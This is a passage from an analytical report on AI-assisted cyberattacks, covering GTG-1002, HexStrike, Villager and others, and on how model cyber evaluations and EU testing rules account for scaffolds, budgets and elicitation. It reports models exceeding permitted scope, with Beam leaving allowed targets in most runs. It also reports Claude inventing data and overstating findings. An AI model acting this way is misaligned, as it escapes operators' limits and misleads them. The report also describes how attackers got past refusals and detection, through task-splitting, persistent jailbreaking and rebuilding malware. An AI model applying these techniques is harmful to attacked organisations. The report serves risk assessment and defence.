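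People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to reach further systems, and which data to take. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In its example of data theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. In both examples, the person did between about 1% and 14% of the total working time.

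Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work across the campaign. It bases this on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain the calculation. It could see only the group's use of Claude, so it may have missed work that people did elsewhere. The share of the work is also a poor measure of how much the model mattered, since an ordinary network scanner carries out nearly every step of a scan.

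Claude made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The framework could check whether an exploit had worked, because a successful exploit sent a signal back from the target. The operators still had to verify Claude's claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

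If "a handful" means three to six, the group succeeded against 10% to 20% of its targets. Anthropic doesn't explain how those organisations differed from the rest, so some of the attacks may have succeeded because the targets were weak. It also doesn't estimate what the same group would have achieved without AI, and state-sponsored groups were breaking into companies and governments long before language models existed. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups may now be able to run attacks like this one, but a campaign by a well-resourced, professional group is weak evidence for that.

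### Criticism and later evidence

Security practitioners complained that the report gave them little to check or use. It contained no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file signatures, that would help other organisations look for the same intruder. One consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". In an article by the news site BleepingComputer, one critic argued that existing detection methods would probably catch the open-source tools. Others thought Anthropic had exaggerated what current AI could do. BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

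Without indicators, outsiders can't confirm the number of victims or how much of the work Claude did. The objection about open-source tools is easier to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which also describes the tools as ordinary. If both are right, AI gave the group speed and scale, and a target with good monitoring had a fair chance of noticing the attack.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, which Anthropic published later, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the GTG-1002 campaign with 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, to count the attack techniques for which each account had used AI. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques. The median account used 16, and several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002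 stood out because of the scaffold that chained its techniques together.

The ratings don't prove that conclusion, though it is plausible. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 on Anthropic's scale, which adds up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. A state-sponsored group that had broken into government systems would score highly on threat profile and impact whatever scaffold it used.

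Guru and colleagues found no statistically distinguishable difference in risk scores between people who used only a chat window, those who connected their own software to the model and those who used agentic coding tools. This seems to count against the importance of scaffolds, but the score doesn't measure how often attacks succeeded. Someone who built dangerous malware in a chat and never used it can also score high.

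### HexStrike-AI and Villager

Attackers don't have to build a framework themselves. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) describes a newly released framework that can direct more than 150 specialised AI agents. SC Media mentions more than a dozen agents, so the larger number probably includes ordinary security tools. The framework also has legitimate uses, such as testing a company's defences with its permission.

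Within hours of the release, Check Point Research found people on criminal forums discussing how to use HexStrike-AI against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a network appliance. They claimed it cut the time to exploit the flaws from days to under ten minutes. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* reports that Check Point supported its account with screenshots of posts by alleged attackers. Such posts are good evidence of interest, but they can't confirm a break-in or show how long it would have taken without the framework.

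Stronger evidence of use came in May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that a suspected Chinese state-linked attacker had deployed HexStrike against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The attacker paired HexStrike with a memory system that, like Incalmo's database, recorded the targets' exposed systems. The agent used that record to choose its next tool. A second framework, Strix, looked for vulnerabilities and checked them. Google doesn't say whether the attacker got into either target's systems.

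There is less evidence on Villager, a tool from a Chinese group called Cyberspike. *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) describes how it connects DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model, to a standard set of security programs. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and the software breaks it into subtasks, runs independent ones in parallel and requests a new plan from the model when one fails. Cyberspike released Villager on the main public repository for Python software in July 2025, and it had about 10,000 downloads within two months.

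Regalado and Rousseau work for Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents. They say that finding Villager "in active use on VirusTotal" confirms that such tools are already in use outside the laboratory. But people upload files to VirusTotal to have them scanned, so finding a program there shows only that someone had a copy. Researchers, professional testers or automated systems may have made some of the downloads. The article describes only hypothetical attacks and names no victim.

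An earlier Cyberspike product gives reason for suspicion because it contained a well-known program for secretly controlling other people's computers. But the evidence published so far shows only that Villager exists and that many people could have used it in an attack.

### Weak targets and a failed agent

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal with limited technical skill used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, according to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*. The attacker found management pages left open to the internet and got in with weak passwords where no second login step was required. Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any flaws in the firewalls themselves.

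The attack worked mostly because the targets were weak. Attackers could already automate password attacks with ordinary scripts, although AI may have let someone with little skill run the campaign on this scale. According to Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026), the attacker showed limited ability against well-protected systems. In the notation S(M, H, B, E), the attacker succeeded by looking for the easiest E.

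Another attacker's pipeline worked as designed, but the attack failed because of how the targets were configured. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking operator who ran DeepSeek in an open-source scaffold called Hermes Agent and controlled it through the messaging app Telegram. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent found 84 installations of one product and downloaded a public exploit for it. It identified one vulnerable installation, but it didn't have a setting that the exploit needed.

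The agent then compared ten product families and chose n8n, a popular tool for automating office work. It sampled about 100 addresses from 25,209 installations in China and found three running vulnerable versions. It also tried more than 50 other targets, but the exploit needed a web form that anyone could open without logging in. The agent never found one, and the session record ends without a successful break-in.

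The same operator had more success with manual attacks, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers. Those attacks used different flaws, so the comparison isn't controlled. A model may also have helped with them. The operator had given OpenAI's Codex access to the folders used to develop exploits, but the chat logs are missing. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused prohibited requests, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

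Unit 42 argues that the autonomous attacks failed narrowly, since targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. It also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes, which seems high for a session in which it checked the versions of about 40 n8n installations. The agent did change its plan after a failure without further human instructions, which the agents in Lohrasbi and colleagues' study seldom did, but the new plan didn't help because the agent had no suitable target.

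The agent also exposed the operation when the operator asked it to share files. It started a file server in the operator's main folder, which made passwords for AI services, target lists and the agent's own session records accessible from the internet. This exposure allowed Unit 42 to study the campaign in such detail.

### Which models attackers use

Recorded attacks have mostly involved models that anyone could get. The Zhuhai-based operator studied by Unit 42 relied on DeepSeek and set up access to Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, but used Claude Code only for connection tests. Unit 42 thinks the operator settled on DeepSeek because it had few safety controls. Weak safety controls can make a less capable model more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses requests.

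Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in its cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable or Mythos models. This doesn't mean attackers were satisfied with ordinary models, because Anthropic's strongest models had extra safeguards and the company could not see which other companies' models the attackers were using. One criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

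A lightweight model can be enough for a narrow job. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which returns instructions for what to tap or swipe, and the program carries them out. The model only has to interpret the screen and choose an action, while ordinary code provides access to the phone and carries out the rest of the attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group believes PROMPTSPY's developers designed it to pursue different goals on the phone, but found no apps containing it in Google's official store.

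Google also reported what it believes is the first case it has seen of attackers using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a web-based administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid password. Criminals had planned to use it widely, but Google and the software's developer may have stopped them in time. Google has high confidence that a model helped both find the flaw and write the exploit. The evidence it describes includes textbook-style code, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw.

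### How much people still direct

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that AI had made attackers more productive at reconnaissance, deception and malware development. By May, it described a shift towards agents that carry out several stages of an attack, but still found that attackers most commonly used models for research and troubleshooting. Anthropic's September report describes more autonomous operations, but Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical.

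| Operation | Who was behind it | Reported reach | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations targeted, with email stolen from at least eight | A person made each targeting decision, while some scheduled jobs ran alone |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted, with several confirmed intrusions or data thefts | People took part in break-ins, while 13 agents collected online material on a schedule |
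| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | One breach exposed data from about 200 of the victim's customers | Agents did nearly all the work in some operations |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Some attack tests ran without supervision |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Some stages ran for hours or days with little human input |

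The activist's campaign is better evidence than GTG-1002 that AI can help people without a state's resources. One person got into at least 14 organisations and built a searchable database with tens of millions of rows of stolen personal information. But these figures come only from Anthropic, which doesn't report how much the activist could have done without AI. The activist and GTG-50020 both used public attack frameworks such as PentAGI, so they didn't have to write all the orchestration software themselves.

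The price of tokens also did little to limit attackers who used stolen accounts, at least until the owner or provider noticed. The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on other people's AI accounts, and affiliates of ShinyHunters used a victim's account for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. Most relied on stolen passwords, unpatched software, exposed services or deceptive messages, but some involved newly discovered flaws. The activist used an undocumented flaw in WordPress against at least four websites. GTG-10007 ran agents that examined security products, wrote possible exploits and tested whether they worked on laboratory copies of the products. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month.

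AI seems to have sped up the ShinyHunters affiliates' existing criminal business. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords with an existing program that needs no language model. Claude was more useful after a break-in, when it could work out how an unfamiliar company's systems fitted together and write scripts to extract data. In one case, the attackers went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Skilled criminals could already do this work, but Anthropic found individual operators handling dozens of victims in parallel.

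In the Russian case, GTG-20006 redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to reach people connected with Ukraine. Microsoft described the same method in July 2026, which partly corroborates Anthropic's account. Anthropic also provides evidence of Claude's role, reporting that the group's agents checked whether security products detected its malicious software and rebuilt it until they no longer did. This loop could shorten how long a new detection rule protects anyone, though Anthropic does not report how often the rebuilt software escaped detection on victims' machines.

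Even so, few attackers in the wider set of 832 accounts used models for the later stages of a break-in. Guru and colleagues found that 69% used them to develop attack tools and other capabilities, while only 6.5% used them to move between machines inside a network. The share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, but better detection may explain part of the increase.

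More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more damage. In the operations Anthropic described in September, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations where a person directed every step.

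## What a test of the model alone misses

A developer who tests a model before release can't know which tools, budgets and targets attackers will later choose, so the test score may underestimate or overestimate what those attackers could do.

### Errors and the terms they affect

Most of the possible errors belong to one of the four terms in S(M, H, B, E).

| What the tester does | Term | Likely error in the estimate |
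|---|---|---|
| Tests a version that refuses requests, or an older checkpoint | M | Too low |
| Gives the model no tools, or a scaffold that doesn't suit it | H | Too low |
| Allows one attempt, or stops attempts early | B | Too low |
| Allows more computing than the attacker could afford | B | Too high |
| Leaves out information that a real attacker could find | E | Too low |
| Points the model to the flaw, or builds in a route to the goal | E | Too high |
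| Includes no defenders and no penalty for raising an alarm | E | Too high |
| Rejects correct answers, or accepts wrong ones | None | Either |

The last error affects only what counts as success.

The same test score can understate the risk from one attacker and overstate the risk from another. Suppose a model completes an attack on an undefended test network in 10% of attempts. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts on a similar network has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who gets only one attempt, against a company that stops half of the attacks that would otherwise work, has a 5% chance.

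### Two developers' assessments

In 2025 Amazon assessed Nova Premier, then its most capable model, against the company's own safety thresholds. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes two automated cyber tests. One used public questions on subjects such as types of vulnerability and secure programming, and the other used 40 public capture-the-flag challenges. In both, the team measured the share of items that the model solved "in a single response". Nova Premier did better than its predecessor, Nova Pro, on the questions but not on the challenges.

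The meaning of "a single response" is unclear for the challenges, but it may be one attempt with some tools. In one challenge, the model examined a compressed program, decompressed it, ran it and read out the hidden string, which takes several commands. Krishna and colleagues don't describe the scaffold or say how many steps the model could take, so H and most of B are unknown.

M is also uncertain because Amazon's content filters were on. In the six attempts the team describes in detail, the model solved one challenge, and a filter stopped it before it finished an exploit in another. In the other four, it proposed a sound approach but did not carry it through. Krishna and colleagues suggest that safety training, more than a lack of knowledge, made it stop short. If so, the test partly measured the model's tendency to refuse and may have missed skills that a user could draw out by getting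 past the refusals. The team could have checked by repeating the challenges without the filters. METR, which reviewed Amazon's separate tests of automated AI research, recommended doing this for some of those tests.

Testing Nova Premier with its filters on helps show what customers could do with it, because the model runs on Amazon's computers and customers meet the same kind of safeguards. Amazon's security staff also worked with the model over many exchanges, trying to create malware and find unknown flaws. They concluded that its safeguards held up well, but they did not say how capable it would be without them. Outside reviewers looked at the biological and AI research tests, but not the cyber results.

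Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes its cyber test in more detail. Reflection ran Beam, its first open-weight model, on 50 private challenges from Irregular, ten of which required a long, multi-stage operation. Beam had a command line and standard security tools, and could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, about half of the 21 medium ones, and some of the 14 hard ones, but did not solve the only expert one.

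Reflection calls the score "a property of the harness as much as of the model". It used the public version of its own harness, Mirror, which it had not tuned for security work, and it says a stronger harness could raise the score materially. Beam's results support this because it solved the second-highest number of hard challenges but failed five easy ones, while most of the other models in the comparison solved all or nearly all of the easy ones. A model that can do hard tasks but fails easy ones may be losing points because of mishandled tools or badly formatted commands. Under METR's guidelines, a tester would look for such spurious failures and fix them.

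The report's cyber section also doesn't give the number of attempts per challenge or describe a version of Beam retrained to remove refusals. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss did describe such a version of its model. These omissions matter for an open-weight model because, although Reflection trained Beam to refuse harmful cyber requests, anyone who downloads it can try to undo that training.

Beam's safeguards also looked stronger or weaker depending on how they were tested. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try to get harmful answers from the model, including in 100 cyber scenarios. Individual attempts seldom worked, but an attacker that kept trying could get a harmful answer in most of those scenarios. A refusal rate measured on single requests is therefore a poor guide to whether a persistent attacker will succeed.

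In another of Gray Swan's tests, a capture-the-flag exercise, Beam stayed within its permitted targets in all five runs when it could solve the exercise without leaving them. When the only solution lay outside those targets, it went outside them in four of five runs. Five runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits what happened at OpenAI, where agents with unsolvable tasks looked for answers elsewhere.

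### What $36 of computing added

A developer could know that a better set-up would raise the score without knowing by how much. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tried to measure the increase. The team, mostly at Princeton and separate from the Wei team that described emergent abilities, imagined an attacker with a fixed computing budget. The attacker could use what the agent learned from its own successes and failures, but not a stronger model or expert advice.

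The agent ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, in a scaffold that New York University had built for security puzzles. The main test set was 36 puzzles from a high-school competition, and another 54 were for practice. The agent solved 58% of the test puzzles on average, with one attempt at each and up to 20 rounds of interaction.

To estimate the benefit of repeated attempts, the team ran each puzzle n times, counted the successes c, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k runs would include at least one success:

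1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If 3 of 12 runs succeed, the chance that two randomly chosen runs include at least one success is 1 − 36/66, or about 45%.

The attacker had five ways to spend the budget, which was eight hours on one of Nvidia's H100 processors and cost less than $36.

| Option | Term | What eight hours allowed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
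| More attempts | B | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds each | Large gain, though each extra attempt added less |
| More rounds per attempt | B | 40 rounds took about 2.5 hours | No further gain from a single attempt beyond 40 rounds |
| Rewriting the instructions after each failure | H | Up to 15 attempts | Largest gain |
| Training on the agent's own successes | M | One training run, about 7.1 hours with testing | Better than the original model at every number of attempts tested |
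| Redesigning the agent's workflow | H | About three redesigns | Some better workflows, but uneven results |

The team's main result is a gain of more than 40% over the baseline. The wording suggests a relative gain, which would mean success rose from 58% to at least 81%.

In the best option, the same model read the record of each failed attempt and wrote a short note on what to stop doing and what to try next. The scaffold added the note to the instructions for the next attempt. This took one extra call to the model per attempt. The agent did better than with plain repetition, even though the budget covered fewer than half as many attempts. A test that only repeats the same attempt, even many times, can therefore miss what an attacker could get from a simple change to H.

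Training on successes needed only 33 records from the practice puzzles. Doubling the length of training improved first-try results on those puzzles but made the model's answers less varied, so repeated attempts helped less. As in the earlier work on mathematics, the model became more reliable but found fewer of the rarer solutions.

Wei and colleagues compared their method with seven earlier cyber assessments, including three of leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of the seven allowed repeated attempts, and two varied the number of rounds. None refined the instructions, trained the model on its own results or redesigned the workflow.

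The size of the gain may not carry over to other systems. The puzzles were easy, and each of the 36 counted for nearly three percentage points of the score. The practice puzzles came from the same competition, so the trained model had already practised on similar puzzles. The attacker also always knew when an attempt had succeeded because each puzzle had a hidden string to find, whereas a real intruder often can't tell. But the team used simple methods and left out others that real attackers could use, such as web browsing, expert help and reinforcement learning.

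The gain also depends on whether the attacker can retry. Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker gets only one try against a target that records failed attempts, such as a login page that locks the account. The attacker then has to make any improvements beforehand, on a copy of the target or on similar practice tasks. With a small budget, most of the available gain comes from retrying, which such a target prevents.

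### Is safety a property of the model?

If $36 can change a result this much, it's reasonable to ask whether anyone can call a model safe. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that in most cases nobody can. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and the argument has four steps.

1. Whether an output causes harm usually depends on how someone uses it. A phishing email can read like any other email, and the harm comes from the web page or attachment it leads to.
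2. The user can keep that context from the model. Someone who asks for an email about an urgent deadline doesn't have to mention what the link will do.
3. Without the context, the model can't tell the harmful request from a harmless one. To refuse all phishing emails, it would have to refuse to write emails.
4. Defences against misuse therefore have to be mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

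They allow some exceptions. For example, sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user intends, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them. They also say that training and testing models is still useful, but that safety work has to cover much more.

The second step is well supported. The GTG-1002 group divided its attacks into tasks that each looked legitimate, and Claude carried out many of them. The third step also has some experimental support. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on security requests drawn from 430 vulnerable programs. The requests ranged from explaining a flaw to demonstrating it to building a working exploit. Security experts rated the demonstrations by how close each would bring someone to a usable attack.

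Five of the seven closed models refused every request in the risky group, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models seldom refused anything, and they succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the team could check. Refusing safe requests hinders defenders. Saebo and colleagues note that when Hugging Face was responding to the July 2026 attack, leading commercial models refused to help with essential defensive work, and the company switched to open-weight ones.

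Models draw the line between safe and risky badly partly because the line itself is unclear, even to people who know the technical details. Pairs of experts agreed on the exact rating of a demonstration only about half the time, and on whether it was safe or risky about 82% of the time. Withholding context makes the problem worse, but supplying it wouldn't remove the disagreement.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that, since someone can always find a way to misuse a model, testers should stop asking whether misuse is possible and instead build strong attack pipelines to learn what attackers will soon be able to do. They thought outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that built the best possible pipeline might discover a danger it couldn't fix. This gives developers a reason to avoid such tests, but it doesn't always stop them. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to attack, and Anthropic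 helped develop Incalmo. However, OpenAI rejected its reviewers' advice to use a best-of-several scaffold in every test.

### The model as a ceiling

The four steps concern whether a model will recognise and refuse a harmful request much more than whether it has the skill to carry one out. If a model can't build a certain exploit in any scaffold, with any affordable budget, hiding context from it won't help the attacker. The model therefore sets a ceiling on S, the highest value anyone can reach by changing H, B and E.

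The developer also controls what the model is trained on, who gets access to it and whether its parameters are published, but not the scaffolds that other people build. Reflection says it removed material such as malware source code and collections of exploits from Beam's training data, which is meant to limit the model's cyber skills.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a short reply to the essay, Cullen (2024) argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept some protections in the model, so the two sides differ mostly in emphasis.

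There is good evidence that models have different ceilings. In ExploitBench, every model used the same harness, but only Mythos Preview achieved full code execution. However, a model's ceiling is hard to define because it depends on what software is available. If the scaffold contains a program that can carry out the whole attack, even a very weak model could score close to 100%. Incalmo's ready-made attack programs came some way towards this, and small models did nearly as well as large ones with Incalmo. Someone can therefore raise a model's ceiling by publishing a better scaffold.

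Tests can also show only a lower bound on the most a model can do, as with the best S in the elicitation gap. Reflection AI nevertheless argues that a better harness would not change the overall picture for Beam, because its results fall so steeply between medium and hard challenges. Irregular's own evaluation is consistent with this. Beam's average success rates ranged from 43% to 60% across categories of individual tasks, but it completed no multi-stage scenarios.

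A steep fall in success on hard challenges is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it seems, because a checker and one retry per step can turn near-certain failure into likely success, as the arithmetic of long tasks showed. The other models also did badly, solving only one to six of the 14 hard challenges. But if they all ran in Mirror, as the description implies, a weakness in that harness could have lowered all their scores. Adding a second harness with checkers and retries would have tested Reflection's argument better than adding more models.

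### When the scaffold makes little difference

Scaffolds don't always matter much. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four sets of questions about social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and needless refusals. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds, which produced more than 60,000 scored answers. Gringras registered the plan for the main experiment in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

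Two of the scaffolds, one a loop of reasoning and acting and the other a group of agents, each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls of the model and combines the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points. The choice of scaffold accounted for 0.5% of the variation in results, and the choice of question set accounted for 15.1%.

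The format of the questions affected scores more than most of the scaffolds did. When Gringras removed the answer options and let the models reply in their own words, the score rose by 4.8 points on bias and 19.6 points on flattery. The free answers were marked by a different method, so the higher scores don't show that the models behaved better. Format also helps explain the map-reduce result. When that scaffold split a multiple-choice question into separate calls, it usually left out the answer options, so the model was not answering the question the tester had set.

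This is good evidence that putting a model in a scaffold doesn't always make a large difference, but it is weak evidence about cyber operations. A scaffold can add little when a model is answering a question about bias, because the task only requires text, but a model can't run commands on a network without tools. Gundlach and colleagues studied tasks for agents and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did.

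The averages also hide large differences between models, because opposite changes partly cancel out. In the map-reduce scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on the flattery questions, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each configuration separately, and that one overall safety score is not a sound basis for a release decision. Opus 4.6 helped build the test software, so an independent repeat would be useful. The map-reduce result did remain when Gringras left that model out.

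For cyber tests, the most useful warning is that measurement choices can distort the findings. Using a keyword search for refusals instead of a model as judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of Gringras's five exploratory findings. A cyber tester who counts refusals as inability, or whose scaffold drops part of the instructions, could make similar mistakes without noticing.

### Which stage of an attack becomes cheaper

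Testers can also overstate the danger by measuring a skill that attackers already have. Capture-the-flag challenges have a planted answer and no active defenders, so Reflection calls success on them necessary but not sufficient evidence of a real threat. AISI's ranges are closer to a real attack but also lack active defenders.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for evaluating cyberattack capabilities is designed to identify which stages of an attack take fewer resources with AI. Suppose a skilled attacker needs 10 hours to survey a target, 60 to build an exploit and 30 to move through the network. A model that does the survey in a tenth of the time saves nine of the 100 hours, while one that halves the time needed for the exploit saves 30. A test of surveying skills would show a tenfold improvement from the first model, even though the second is more useful to the attacker. For someone who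 can't build exploits, help at that stage could make the attack possible.

Testing single stages can also reveal a risk that a test of the whole attack misses. Beam finished none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, but it succeeded on about half of the individual tasks. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled people limited help with narrow tasks. A pipeline that gives Beam one task at a time could also make use of it.

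Saebo and colleagues measured how much one stage can help the next. They asked two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, to build exploits with a budget of 5 million tokens. In half the conditions, the models also received a working demonstration of the flaw.

| What the demonstration provided | Model | Exploits built without it | Exploits built with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong, reusable technique but no complete attack | DeepSeek | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
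| A strong, reusable technique but no complete attack | MiMo | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| A complete attack, or nearly so | DeepSeek | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| A complete attack, or nearly so | MiMo | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

The demonstrations also greatly reduced the number of tokens the models used. The results in the last two rows are unsurprising because those demonstrations left almost nothing to do. The first two rows are more informative because the models still had to finish the attack. Across those two rows, the combined success rate rose from 52% to 73%, though with only 24 programs the true effect could be quite different.

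Attackers can get such demonstrations from public sources, from a person or from another model, so a model that fails when it starts from nothing may succeed as the last stage of a pipeline. To detect this, a tester has to run the model both on the whole task and on the later stages with good material from the earlier ones.

### What a useful result has to state

Readers need to know the test conditions to judge how far a score applies to an attacker. The assessments of Nova Premier, Beam and Princeton's agent differ widely in what they disclose about their capture-the-flag tests.

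| Item | Nova Premier | Beam | Princeton's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Content filters on | Trained to refuse harmful requests, no retrained version described | Original and retrained versions |
| Scaffold | Not described | Mirror, not tuned for security | New York University's agent, plus redesigned versions |
| Tools | Not listed | Command line and standard security software | The agent's own, without its option to give up |
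| Budget per attempt | "A single response" | 1,000 commands | Usually 20 rounds, with other limits tested |
| Attempts | Apparently one | Not stated | One to several, with results for each number |
| Environment | Offline puzzles | Isolated machines without defenders | Offline puzzles without defenders |
| Margin for improvement | None given | "Materially" higher with a better harness, no figure | More than 40% for under $36 |

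The last row is the hardest to fill in. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and publishing the results that show this. That was practical with their small model. The newest models AISI tested were still improving when they reached its limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, so a tester may have to report how fast the score was still rising when the money ran out. Estimating the margin for H takes at least a second, well-made scaffold. For an open-weight model, the tester also needs a retrained version.

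The margin can change whether a developer adds safeguards. Suppose a developer will add them if a model can solve 50% of a set of challenges, and the model scores 40%. The model seems not to need them, but a relative gain of 40%, like the one at Princeton, would raise its score to 56%. That gain comes from one small model on easy puzzles, so other developers can't just apply it to their own scores. They have to measure the margin for the model they plan to release, and again when better scaffolds appear.

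## What evaluation rules require of developers

The rules a developer works under determine whether it has to make these measurements. Some rules apply to the model, and others to the model with its tools or to the finished product. They also differ in whether one test before release is enough. The European Union has written detailed rules on this, and the largest developers have policies of their own.

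### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act uses training computation as a stand-in for capability, and presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic calculations.

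A developer can estimate this total without testing the model, so a poor scaffold can't lower it. But it reflects only part of M and none of H, B or E. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A 4-billion-parameter model, like the one the Vienna team trained, would therefore need more than 400 trillion tokens of training text to reach the threshold. The team's extra training greatly improved that model but added almost nothing to the total.

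An ordinary model in a well-built pipeline is therefore likely to fall outside these duties. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed guidance intended a narrow scope. In a statement collected in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They say the threshold may have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but warn that it might soon stop identifying the right ones.

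Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models that breach these duties, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The AI Office, which supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, the lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

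### What a test has to include

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the detailed guidance on testing. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily and use it to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test their models.

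The chapter applies to developers of models, not of AI systems. But it asks them to consider, when they assess a model, the architecture of the system it will be part of, the other software around it and the computing available while it runs, as far as they can foresee these.

An appendix on elicitation sets two minimum standards. Testers have to match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios and the way people are likely to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools. The developer judges likely use by looking at the products it plans and those it knows others have built on similar models. The appendix lists fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and changes to computing budgets, scaffolds and tools as suitable methods.

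The test team also needs the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs or refusals that lower the scores. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Independent outsiders must also test the model in most cases. By these standards, Amazon's automated cyber tests of Nova Premier, which left the content filters on and counted single responses, would not be enough by themselves.

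One weakness is that developers write their own risk scenarios. The Code describes the outside criminals who might try to steal a model's parameters as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It gives no such figures for attackers who misuse the model, so the developer is fairly free to choose the user u in the formula for the elicitation gap. A company that imagines a lone novice could satisfy the first standard with a much weaker scaffold than a company that imagines a professional group would need. A separate requirement to use state-of-the-art methods limits this freedom, but people may disagree about what counts as state of the art.

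Developers also have to add a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation, though the Code doesn't set its size. In the earlier example, a model scored 40% against a limit of 50%. A five-point margin would still let it pass, although a better set-up could raise its score to 56%.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this appendix with what eight AI companies had reported about their tests. It records, for example, flexible token limits in cyber tests. Such a comparison shows which techniques companies say they use, but not how much those techniques improved performance.

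### When a developer has to test again

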